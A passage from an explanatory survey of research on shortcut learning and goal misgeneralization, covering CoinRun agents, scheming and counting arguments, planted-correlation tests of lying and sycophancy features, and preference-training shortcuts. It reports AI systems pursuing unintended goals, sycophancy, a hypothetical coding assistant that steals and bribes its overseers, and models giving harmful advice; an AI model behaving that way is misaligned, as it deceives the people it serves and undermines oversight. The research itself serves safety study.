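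Software researchers have versions of the method that account for some bugs being harder to find than others. These can correct for flaws that auditors rarely find, but not for flaws that no audit could detect, because those never appear in the data. Webster and Kemp suggest treating the simple estimate as a lower bound. The second team's audit would be more informative if it used a different kind of test from the first, such as swapping parts of the input instead of removing them, because fewer flaws would then be missed by both teams.

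## The CoinRun agent: the difference between an input feature and a learned goal

The shortcuts described so far are all properties of an input, such as a negation, a marker on an X-ray or the length of an answer. A model that looks aligned could instead have learned a goal its designers never intended, and pursue it competently. The standard demonstration uses a small video game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other hazards.

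Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play this game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they have led to reward. The experiment went as follows:

1. They generated 100,000 levels, all with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end, which is where the game normally puts it.
2. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. After 200 million time steps it reached the coin reliably.
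3. They moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level, without training the agent any further.
4. They counted how often the agent missed the coin and went on to the end.

The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It is harder to say how often it did so, because a character that crosses a whole level will touch some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained the same kind of agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the small difference, so its score is weak evidence that it was still looking for coins.

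Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that treats the coin as invisible, so seeing the coin may have had a slight effect. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's score.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for moved coins, and it improved further when they moved the coin in more levels. At 2%, an agent that only moves right and touches half of the moved coins by accident would lose about 1% of the available reward. That small loss was apparently enough to produce the first improvement.

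A few counterexamples don't always prevent a shortcut, though. In a maze version of the experiment, the agent had to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. The language inference models also learned the word-overlap rule even though it gave the wrong answer for almost 11% of the training pairs it applied to.

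### Two ways to fail in a new situation

In the changed levels, the agent still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it went to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an aim that coincided with the intended one only in training. If the agent had died or got stuck, it would have lost a capability. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous than such a loss, which can cause accidents, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

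They also give a formal definition, which compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if it came from pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over the possible reward functions. $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the probability of the path if it came from a fixed rule $d$ for what to do in each situation, averaged over the possible rules. Both averages are weighted by $\eta$, how plausible each reward function or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

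The researchers calculated both quantities for paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. A direct path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Random wandering, followed by a memorized route if the path crossed it, had a probability of 0.07. So the definition handles clear cases correctly. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and for CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal by watching the agent and running further tests.

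### What a goal adds to a feature

A classifier's shortcut only links an input to a label, while a goal links many actions to one result. A network that mistakes a bird feeder for a hummingbird mislabels one photograph but does nothing to influence the next one. An agent with a goal may jump in one place and wait in another because both actions serve that goal, and it can make a new plan when an obstacle makes the old one useless.

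By this standard, the CoinRun agent is a borderline case. Its network has no memory and chooses each move from the current screen alone, so it can't carry a plan from one screen to the next. In form, it is an image classifier whose labels are game moves. If it has anything like a goal, the goal can only show in how its separate choices fit together.

Another agent from the same study seemed to have learned the goal of collecting keys, but its behavior rested on a crude visual feature. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and got a reward for opening each chest, which used up a key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those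 pictures.

### Aiming for the end, or just moving right?

The CoinRun agent might aim to reach the right-hand end of the level, or it might simply move right and jump when an obstacle appears. Both descriptions fit its behavior in ordinary levels about equally well, but testing it in unusual levels could distinguish between them.

| Situation | If the agent aims for the end | If it only moves right | What happened |
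|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can pass through the end wall | It stops or comes back | It keeps going | It kept going, 114 times out of 114 |
| The agent has reached the end, but the level continues | It does something else | It keeps pushing right | It kept jumping against the wall |
| The way to the end starts with a long detour to the left | It takes the detour | It gets stuck | No result |
| A new device, such as a lift, offers a quicker route | It may learn to use the device | It ignores the device | No result |

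Langosco and colleagues ran the test with the end wall. Armstrong and colleagues observed the jumping in a level where the coin was visible behind the agent. Both results favor the simpler description, but neither settles the question. An agent whose goal was to get as far right as possible would also pass through the wall, and an agent with nothing left to gain has no reason to stop jumping. A level that required a long detour to the left would be a better test, because a habit of moving right couldn't explain why the agent took it.

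Armstrong and colleagues trained a different agent that turned back for a coin in the same situation where the standard agent had kept jumping. Their company's proprietary method had produced two guesses about what earned the reward, and a person only had to pick the right one. The agent trained on that guess collected 71.70% of the moved coins.

The CoinRun experiment is therefore good evidence that the standard agent did not aim for the coin, but much weaker evidence that it aimed for anything else. Langosco and colleagues claim only that it appeared to optimize a different reward. They say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained model searches internally for ways to achieve an objective.

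*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea behind such tests to define intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been certain anyway. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were sure to grow without water. By this definition, the standard CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, because putting a coin directly in front of it did not change its course. An agent trained with coins in many places did intend to get the coin, because it no longer headed for the end when a coin was put directly in front of it.

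Researchers can try the same test on a language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

But the test can give odd results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. They also warn that, under the definition, any system that adapts its behavior may count as having intentions,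 which would presumably include a thermostat.

### Looking inside the agents

The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than earlier, and that whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The estimates peaked when the agent was just in front of the end wall, yet the actor went straight through the wall whenever it could. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so describing the agent as having one stored goal would be misleading.

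Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found something closer to a goal in a network trained to solve mazes. They identified 11 channels (groups of internal units) that track the location of the cheese, and they could steer the network toward a different target by changing a single activation. This is hard to explain as a fixed reflex, since the network could use its navigation skill to head for a target the researchers had picked. They conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

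An apparent goal can also depend on a very simple feature. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, as if it had learned to seek yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

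Such a network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent that has learned to find the line in the green grid can see a yellow gem there but not a red line. Which grid an agent relied on seemed to be arbitrary. When offered a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their preference between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much of the apparent preference for yellow therefore came from an accident of how computers store color. Although a shortcut determined which object the agents went to, they had a general skill at reaching objects, needing about 4 steps where random movement took 96.

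Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how consistent such preferences are. They trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, some in a single stage and most in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. For each agent they gave every object a score $s$, and predicted the choice between objects A and B with the formula

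$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not required the agents to be consistent about pairs they had never seen. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward.

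We would expect an agent with a goal to be consistent and persistent, but a simple attraction to conspicuous features would also produce consistent choices. Brown and Young found that some features did attract agents more than others, with shape generally mattering more than color.

### A language model that asks "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization can occur in any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. It requires only that two rules fit the training data about equally well and lead to different behavior elsewhere.

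Shah and colleagues' language-model example uses Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 after asking the user for the value of each unknown. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering.

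Gopher was not just copying the samples, or it would have asked two questions every time. Still, "goal" seems too strong a word, because every sample dialogue began with a question from the computer, and a habit of starting with a question would explain the mistake equally well.

Their other main example is more convincing. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know in advance, and during training a bot often showed it the right order. Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around obstacles, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information needed to detect the problem. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of capability.

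Following a partner bot on a new route can't be a habit of moving in one direction, as the CoinRun agent's movement to the right could be. It is better evidence of a goal, though the goal could still be fairly simple, such as staying close to the bot.

### One phenomenon or two?

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a model's behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view it as doing some task well. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to achieve it. Many classifier shortcuts therefore count as goal misgeneralization, and Shah and colleagues list several. One is the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, whose misgeneralized goal would be to detect the hospital. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) extends the comparison to a language model trained on questions whose right answer was always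 option A, and describes the model as pursuing a position.

There are good reasons to treat these cases as one phenomenon. In each, the training data did not distinguish the intended property from a substitute, and the model learned the substitute. More varied data can also help in each case, if the designers think of the right variation.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning similar, but says that the former emphasizes shortcut reward functions and the latter is about shortcut policies. A policy specifies what to do in each situation, while a reward function specifies what counts as success, so a capable system could use a reward function to work out what to do in a new situation. On this view, a feature error lacks the persistence and planning that make a wrong goal dangerous.

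Shah and colleagues accept much of this, since they too expect coherent pursuit of a wrong goal to do more harm than random failure. They imagine a future coding assistant whose goal is to get people to approve its code. It writes useful code until it can steal money and bribe them. They call the story's details quite implausible, but a network that only recognizes hospital markers could not do anything like it.

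The two sides therefore agree about most of the facts. Grouping both problems together is reasonable for explaining how a model learned the wrong thing, but misleading when someone uses the number of known shortcuts to estimate how many models have dangerous goals.

### Which way the estimate moves

A language model could rely on many wrong cues without having a wrong goal. For example, training on people's preferences can reward features that merely tend to accompany good answers, and a model might pick up a dozen of these without working toward anything. To have a wrong goal, a model needs a substitute for the intended goal that fits the training data, as a shortcut does, and the ability to pursue that substitute across different situations. Other things being equal, fewer models should have a wrong goal than rely on a wrong cue, so the record of classifier shortcuts probably overstates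 how many models have a wrong goal.

The share of good outputs with an unintended cause could move the other way. A cue matters only in the inputs that contain it, while a goal can influence everything a model does. If the CoinRun agent never aimed for the coin, then every coin it collected in training was a success with an unintended cause. More levels of the same kind would not have revealed this. (Researchers have since trained a language model to hide an objective on purpose, partly to find out what it takes to detect one.)

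As an invented example, suppose 100 models each produce the same number of good outputs. Thirty of them rely on cues for 4% of their good outputs, and two others have a wrong goal behind all of theirs. The cues would then account for 1.2% of all good outputs and the wrong goals for 2%, so the wrong goals would explain more of the good behavior even though fewer models have them.

We can't use the experiments to replace these invented numbers with real ones, because most of the experiments were designed to show the effect. Langosco and colleagues got consistent results across ten random seeds, so the effect is reproducible, but they had chosen environments in which a substitute goal was available. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were deliberately designed and so provide little information about how likely the problem is.

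In one of their games, agents trained only in short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The team got this result only after making the monsters faster, because the agents had been running away instead of picking up shields. Other ideas didn't work. The team had thought that a language model that summarizes news might invent facts when given essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behavior looked more like general confusion than competent pursuit of a goal.

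When researchers didn't set up a failure deliberately, it can be hard to tell whether it is goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This might be goal misgeneralization, if the model had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case the cause was faulty feedback rather than goal misgeneralization.

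To measure how often goal misgeneralization occurs, Shah and colleagues suggest taking features that stay fixed throughout training, varying them in tests, and recording what fraction lead to it. The coin's position is one such feature. For a language model, the list would be very long and would include facts about the world that nobody thinks to vary, such as the absence of a major war.

The random seed used in training can also affect what an agent prefers, which adds another difficulty. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in their seed, and found just one that stayed highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. They could find it because their simplified maze had cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They point out that repeating such an experiment with frontier models would be infeasible.

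## Planted correlations in language models: which cue training picks

When two rules fit the training data equally well, the data can't determine which one a model learns, so the training process must. Ajeya Cotra explained why this matters for AI alignment in a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes. In her example, the reader sees imaginary objects called "thneebs", which are all red and all the same shape. The reader then sees two new objects, one with the same shape but a different color and one that is red but has a different shape. Most people would call the first one a thneeb. Cotra writes that neural networks usually go by color and pick the second.

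Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's connections to improve its performance on the training examples. If SGD first arrives at a network that recognizes red, that network labels every training image correctly, so there is little pressure to turn it into one that recognizes the shape. Cotra points out that nothing has malfunctioned here. The network started with different assumptions from ours, and the training images don't show that ours are right. (Which cue is easier also varies. Brown and Young's maze agents generally went more by shape than by color.)

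Cotra applies the same reasoning to powerful future models that people train by rewarding behavior they approve of. Such a model might behave well because its goal is to help (a Saint), because its goal is approval (a Sycophant), or because behaving well for now will let it pursue some other goal later (a Schemer). All three could get high ratings. In her account, optimists expect Saints to be the easiest for SGD to find. They think rewarding honest answers to questions people can check will probably produce a model that is also honest where people are mistaken. Pessimists expect Schemers to be the easiest to find. The thneeb example shows only that good performance can have different causes, so it doesn't establish which group is right.

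### Counting the possible rules

One way to estimate how likely a model is to have an unintended goal is to count the goals that would lead it to behave well in training. There are many such goals, the argument goes, and very few are the intended one, so the model probably has an unintended goal. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against a version of this argument that Joe Carlsmith had given for expecting schemers.

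Their main objection is that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer every problem while getting the training problems right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

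Almost all of these give wrong answers to most of the other problems. If SGD picked one at random, the network would fail on new sums, but real networks do learn to add.

Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many of these lay close to ordinary SGD's path, yet SGD ended at a network that got 98.5% of the new examples right.

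According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to treat all possible outcomes as equally likely, because the result then depends on how one divides them up. A May 2026 blog post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord (a straight line between two points on a circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's end points at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It has no single value until someone specifies how to pick the chord. Similarly, assigning a probability to a model's goals requires some knowledge of how training selects them.

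The post's author grants in the comments that counting is still some evidence, though weaker the further the count is from how people train these systems. The author also gives an example of how counting can mislead. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet it turns out not to be hard to create a selection process that reliably produces legs.

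#### Simplicity

A better count gives each rule a weight. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A simple rule fixes only some of a network's settings and leaves the rest free, so far more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one. Counting settings instead of rules therefore predicts that networks will generalize. If $w(r)$ is the share of settings that produce rule $r$, and SGD is roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the data, then the probability of a rule that fits is

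$$P(r \mid \text{data}) = \frac{w(r)}{\sum_{r'\ \text{fits the data}} w(r')}.$$

Suppose the intended rule has a weight of 0.01 and 1,000 unintended rules also fit the data. The intended rule has a probability of 91% if each unintended rule has a weight of 0.000001, but only 9% if each has a weight of 0.0001. The number of unintended rules is the same in both cases, so we can learn little from that number alone about how likely the intended rule is.

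Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple rules. It helps explain why they learn to add and why they take shortcuts, since the simplest rule that fits the data may not be the intended one.

For this reason, Belrose and Pope's comparison with memorization is less reassuring than they suggest. Testing a network on new examples from the same source reveals whether it has only memorized its training examples, but not whether it has learned a shortcut. The COVID-19 networks did well on such tests, and the problem showed up only when someone tried X-rays from other hospitals. Belrose and Pope also cite work in which training performance predicted performance on test sets that looked fairly different, which is better evidence. They conclude that deep learning has a strong bias toward networks that generalize as people want, since it would otherwise not be economically useful. But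 deep learning could be very useful overall and still often go wrong where a simpler cue works as well in training as the intended one.

"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" puts the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. It argues in part that scheming would be hard to learn, because the model would have to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming. Agreeing with the user requires no such shift, so a low probability of scheming is little evidence about simpler unintended causes.

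Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is always a fact about which goal a system has. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since either aim would have fed it equally well. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is only a way of describing patterns in behavior, and that a system that does the right thing in every situation it is likely to meet has the right aim in every sense that matters in practice. On this view, asking whether good behavior has an unintended cause means asking how the system would behave in other situations. Auditors already use counterfactual tests to ask this about shortcuts, but they would still need to work out which situations are likely.

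### Whether scale removes causal confusion

One argument against expecting larger models and more data to solve the problem is causal confusion, which means being wrong about what causes what. Suppose someone wears shorts and buys ice cream whenever it is sunny. A model that sees the clothes and the purchases, but not the weather, can predict the purchases well from the shorts. If the model had to sell ice cream, it might advise people to put on shorts, which wouldn't make them buy any.

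Data from more places doesn't help, because the model still can't see the weather. With $z$ for the weather, the pattern it learns is

$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = \sum_z P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}, z)\,P(z \mid \text{shorts}).$$

For example, suppose people in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones. In a city where 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny, the overall rate is 74%. In a city where only 20% of those days are sunny, it is 26%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both cities, with no way to tell them apart, will predict 50%. That figure is wrong for both cities, and more data from them will only reinforce it.

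People who make this argument worry most about models that learn from a fixed dataset and then act, because a model's own actions create situations that the dataset didn't contain. They think the problem is more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than from being competent.

Critics reply that language models are trained on a great deal of text about causes, including explanations of why correlation isn't causation. Most people, too, learned from books rather than experiments that the moon causes the tides. A network might also infer the missing variable, since something must explain why shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together. Defenders of the argument answer that the model could infer such a variable only tentatively, because confirming it would require experiments or labels.

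A model can reduce its errors by learning both true causes and coincidences, so it may have the right explanation available without using it. Something like this happens in image classifiers, where researchers could correct a reliance on shortcuts by retraining only the last layer, because the earlier layers had already learned the intended feature. This is a reply to the objection that larger models should gradually discard shallow patterns because true causes compress data better than coincidences do.

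The argument is strongest when something important is hidden from the model. In many of the documented shortcuts, nothing was hidden. For example, a photograph can show both the hummingbird and the feeder. The result then depends on which of the two visible cues the model learns to use, and researchers can test this by planting both.

### Thirty-seven features in competition

In August 2026, researchers reported a large test of this kind on text. Suppose a classifier must distinguish computer code from prose, but all the code in its training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The classifier could learn either difference. To find out which it learned, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on those two combinations and tested it on the other two, English code and Spanish prose.

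| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, category X | Test |
| Prose | Test | Training, category Y |

The fine-tuned model put Spanish prose in category X and English code in category Y, so it was sorting by language. A model that had learned to recognize code would have put the English code in X.

The researchers did the same with 37 features, such as whether a passage is all in capitals, tells a story, gives harmful advice or states a falsehood. They could build all four combinations for 663 pairs of features. Each pair can be matched in two ways (Spanish with code, or Spanish with prose), so there were 1,326 contests. One language model wrote most of the passages and another checked that they had the right features. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it for each contest and trained probes on its activations.

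For each contest between features A and B, they averaged the model's log-odds in favor of A over the two test combinations. They then looked for a single strength score $s$ per feature that would account for these averages:

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

As with chess ratings, a difference in score translates into odds: if feature A scores 5 higher than feature B, the model typically follows A at odds of about 150 to 1 when the two conflict.

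To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted its winner from the others. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. So the cue a model learns is largely predictable, at least when one is clearly stronger. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed the winner. About 40% of those fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

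#### Where the safety-related features ranked

The strongest features included language and leetspeak (replacing some letters with digits), which are noticeable throughout a passage. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest.

In one experiment, the first-person training passages contained lies and the impersonal ones were accurate. The model was then given an impersonal passage in which every sentence was absurdly false, including the claim that the largest muscle is the eardrum. It grouped this passage with the accurate, impersonal ones at odds of about 3,000 to 1.

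This could matter for classifiers trained to detect bad behavior. Suppose that in all the training examples, a model gives sycophantic answers exactly when the user is seeking validation. A classifier trained on those examples may learn to detect users who seek validation, and then miss sycophancy toward anyone else.

Part of the explanation may be that, unlike recognizing capital letters, recognizing a lie takes knowledge that such a small model lacks. When the researchers repeated the safety-related contests with Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 16 times larger, fine-tuning strengthened all of these features. Harmfulness gained a lot and became more competitive, while the others gained less.

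In some runs, the prompt also named the intended feature, for example by telling the model to sort passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, this usually moved the result toward the named feature, and with the larger model it worked even when that feature was lying. It hardly affected the probes, which use only the model's activations, because the instruction changed the model's answer but not how those activations represented the passage.

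#### Counterexamples and trained behavior

Adding exceptions to the training data can also change which cue the model learns. When the researchers added a third combination, labeled by the weaker feature, nearly every pair moved toward that feature. If the original data contrasted Spanish code with English prose, this would mean adding English code to category X alongside the Spanish code. The model then got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviors, where the gap in strength between the two features was too large. Varying the training data, which helped the CoinRun agent, therefore doesn't work for every pair of cues.

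Other tests are more relevant to dispositions because they trained the model to act differently in two kinds of situation, such as being truthful in one and lying in the other, or being cheerful in one and gloomy in the other. Whenever two features distinguished the situations and one was clearly stronger, the behavior came to depend on the stronger feature, as the labels had. This suggests that a cue can determine when a language model is truthful, just as it determines how a classifier sorts passages. These tests used an earlier list of 21 features and only pairs in which one feature was clearly stronger, so they provide less evidence about closely matched features.

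The write-up gives its overall story about an 80% chance of being right, but says it is more likely than not that at least one of its conclusions is wrong. AI agents did much of the programming, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The write-up's main worry is the passages, which were only spot-checked. The broad ranking is probably more reliable than any single result, because the probes ranked the features almost identically in four other models and the fine-tuning rankings were also similar.

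### Preference training and ties

Developers often shape a language model's behavior with comparisons instead of category labels. People or other models choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. Some developers first train a reward model to predict these choices. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a 2025 paper, lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the shortcuts that reward models exploit.

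Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, calculate how much weight such features get under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that the model scores a response by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results, and that training changes these scores only slightly. With unlimited data, training then changes the weights by

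$$\tilde{\theta}^{*} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference between preferred and rejected responses in each feature, $\Sigma$ describes how these differences vary together, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. The number of comparisons doesn't appear, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change the weights.

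A shortcut such as length can get weight in two ways. Preferred responses may be longer on average, or length may correlate with quality, so that some of the weight meant for quality ends up on length. Moya and colleagues prove that in either case the weight on the shortcut is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only if the numbers balance exactly.

An example shows why that exception matters. Suppose quality and length are the only features, each scaled so that the average squared difference between paired responses is 1, and the correlation between the differences is 0.5. Preferred responses lead by 0.4 in quality on average. If they lead by 0.3 in length, the formula gives length 40% as much weight as quality, but if they lead by 0.2, it gives length no weight. The second case occurs when raters judge only by quality and length tends to increase in proportion to quality, because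 length then doesn't help predict the raters' choices once quality is known. The result is therefore most worrying when raters like long answers for their own sake, or when the model measures quality poorly and length makes up for it.

Weight on a shortcut also does no harm while the correlation lasts. Moya and colleagues split the performance loss in deployment into a part that shrinks with more training data and a part that doesn't, which comes from changes in the correlations. They saw the same pattern in a small neural network that doesn't satisfy their assumptions. Its accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

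Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in their shortcut features and labels one of each pair the winner at random. A model that confidently prefers one of them must be relying on something other than quality, and the random labels raise its loss. If it gives the longer response a 90% chance of winning, its average loss is about 1.20, compared with 0.69 if it gives each response 50%. Developers don't have to know what the shortcuts are, as long as some of the tied pairs differ in them.

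#### Choosing a hotel

To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also gave irrelevant facts, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In training, these facts had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value. The researchers then tested the model with the correlation intact, removed and reversed.

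| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant facts | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant facts | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties helped considerably and cost almost nothing on the original task. The models trained with ties saw more data in total, but this is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the two kinds of ties had different effects in equal amounts. (It is less clear how many ties there were. The paper gives the mixing parameter as 0.3, but uses it in one place for the share of ties and elsewhere for the share of ordinary comparisons.)

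The ordinary model was right 64% of the time when the correlation was reversed. If it had used only the irrelevant facts, it would have been wrong nearly every time, so it had learned something about price, distance and rating even though the irrelevant facts would have served almost as well. When the correlation was absent, its accuracy fell by 18 points, or about a fifth of its right answers. The share that depended on the shortcut could be higher, because some of the remaining right answers were presumably lucky guesses between two hotels.

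Oddly, the model trained on the more varied ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. Training on ties should push the weight on irrelevant facts toward zero, and a model that gave them no weight would do equally well on both tests. The reversed test may have been easier, in which case the ordinary model's 64% understates how much the shortcut hurt its performance.

Tie training also depends on the judge recognizing ties. A judge who mistakes polish for quality will declare ties between responses that are not equally good, and the method can't correct this. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds that random labels don't remove the bias in the ordinary comparisons. Its own method adds comparisons biased in the opposite direction by a calibrated amount. This cancels the average bias but can still leave some weight on style if style and factual accuracy are correlated. *Selective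 Tie Learning* (2026) handles limited budgets by choosing the ties that most affect the model's reliance on shortcuts.

### Ordinary data and pretraining

In both sets of experiments, the planted cue agreed with the intended one in all or nearly all of the training examples. A model that had learned the planted cue could therefore gain little or no accuracy by also learning the intended one. The experiments show which cue a model learns when the training data barely favor either, but not how often ordinary data are like that. Most natural cues, like the individual words in SNLI, predict the label much less reliably, so a model has to learn other things to score well.

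Large datasets also tend to contain exceptions to surface cues. In the August 2026 experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. If that holds generally, a cue that is right in 99.9% of a million examples has 1,000 exceptions, which might be enough to teach a model the difference between the cue and the intended feature. The exceptions in MNLI didn't stop models from learning the word-overlap rule, but planted correlations probably still exaggerate how often training would pick a surface cue in ordinary data.

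The exaggeration may be smaller for preference data, because the exceptions there can be mislabeled. Raters reward responses that look good to them, and most of these are good. A rater fooled by a response that only looks good will prefer it, and training on that example pushes the model to follow appearances. More comparisons from the same raters would add more such examples.

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, could make the intended concept easier to learn, because the model may already represent it before fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed. Naming a feature could only have worked because the model partly understood the words, and naming worked better in the larger model. The pretrained RoBERTa also did better than the older InferSent on SNLI items with misleading cues. But pretraining also teaches a model to recognize Spanish, formal prose and flattery, which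 makes shortcuts easier to learn too. In Qwen3-1.7B, lying and sycophancy remained among the weakest features at every layer probed.

Pretraining's clearest advantage is that it lets developers tell the model what they mean. Zech and colleagues' X-ray network couldn't take an instruction to look for pneumonia and ignore the hospital, but a language model can use one, at least during fine-tuning. This is a reason to expect fewer shortcuts in language models than in older classifiers trained on equally flawed data. However, the instruction has to name the right property, and the experiments tested instructions on sorting passages, where the researchers knew exactly which property they wanted.

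## Refusal training: whether models decline harmful requests for the intended reason

Refusing harmful requests is perhaps the most direct case of aligned-looking behavior. When a language model declines to help with a burglary, its developers hope it does so because of the harm the user has in mind. But harmful requests also tend to share alarming words, stock phrases and formatting, and a model could learn to refuse because of those instead.

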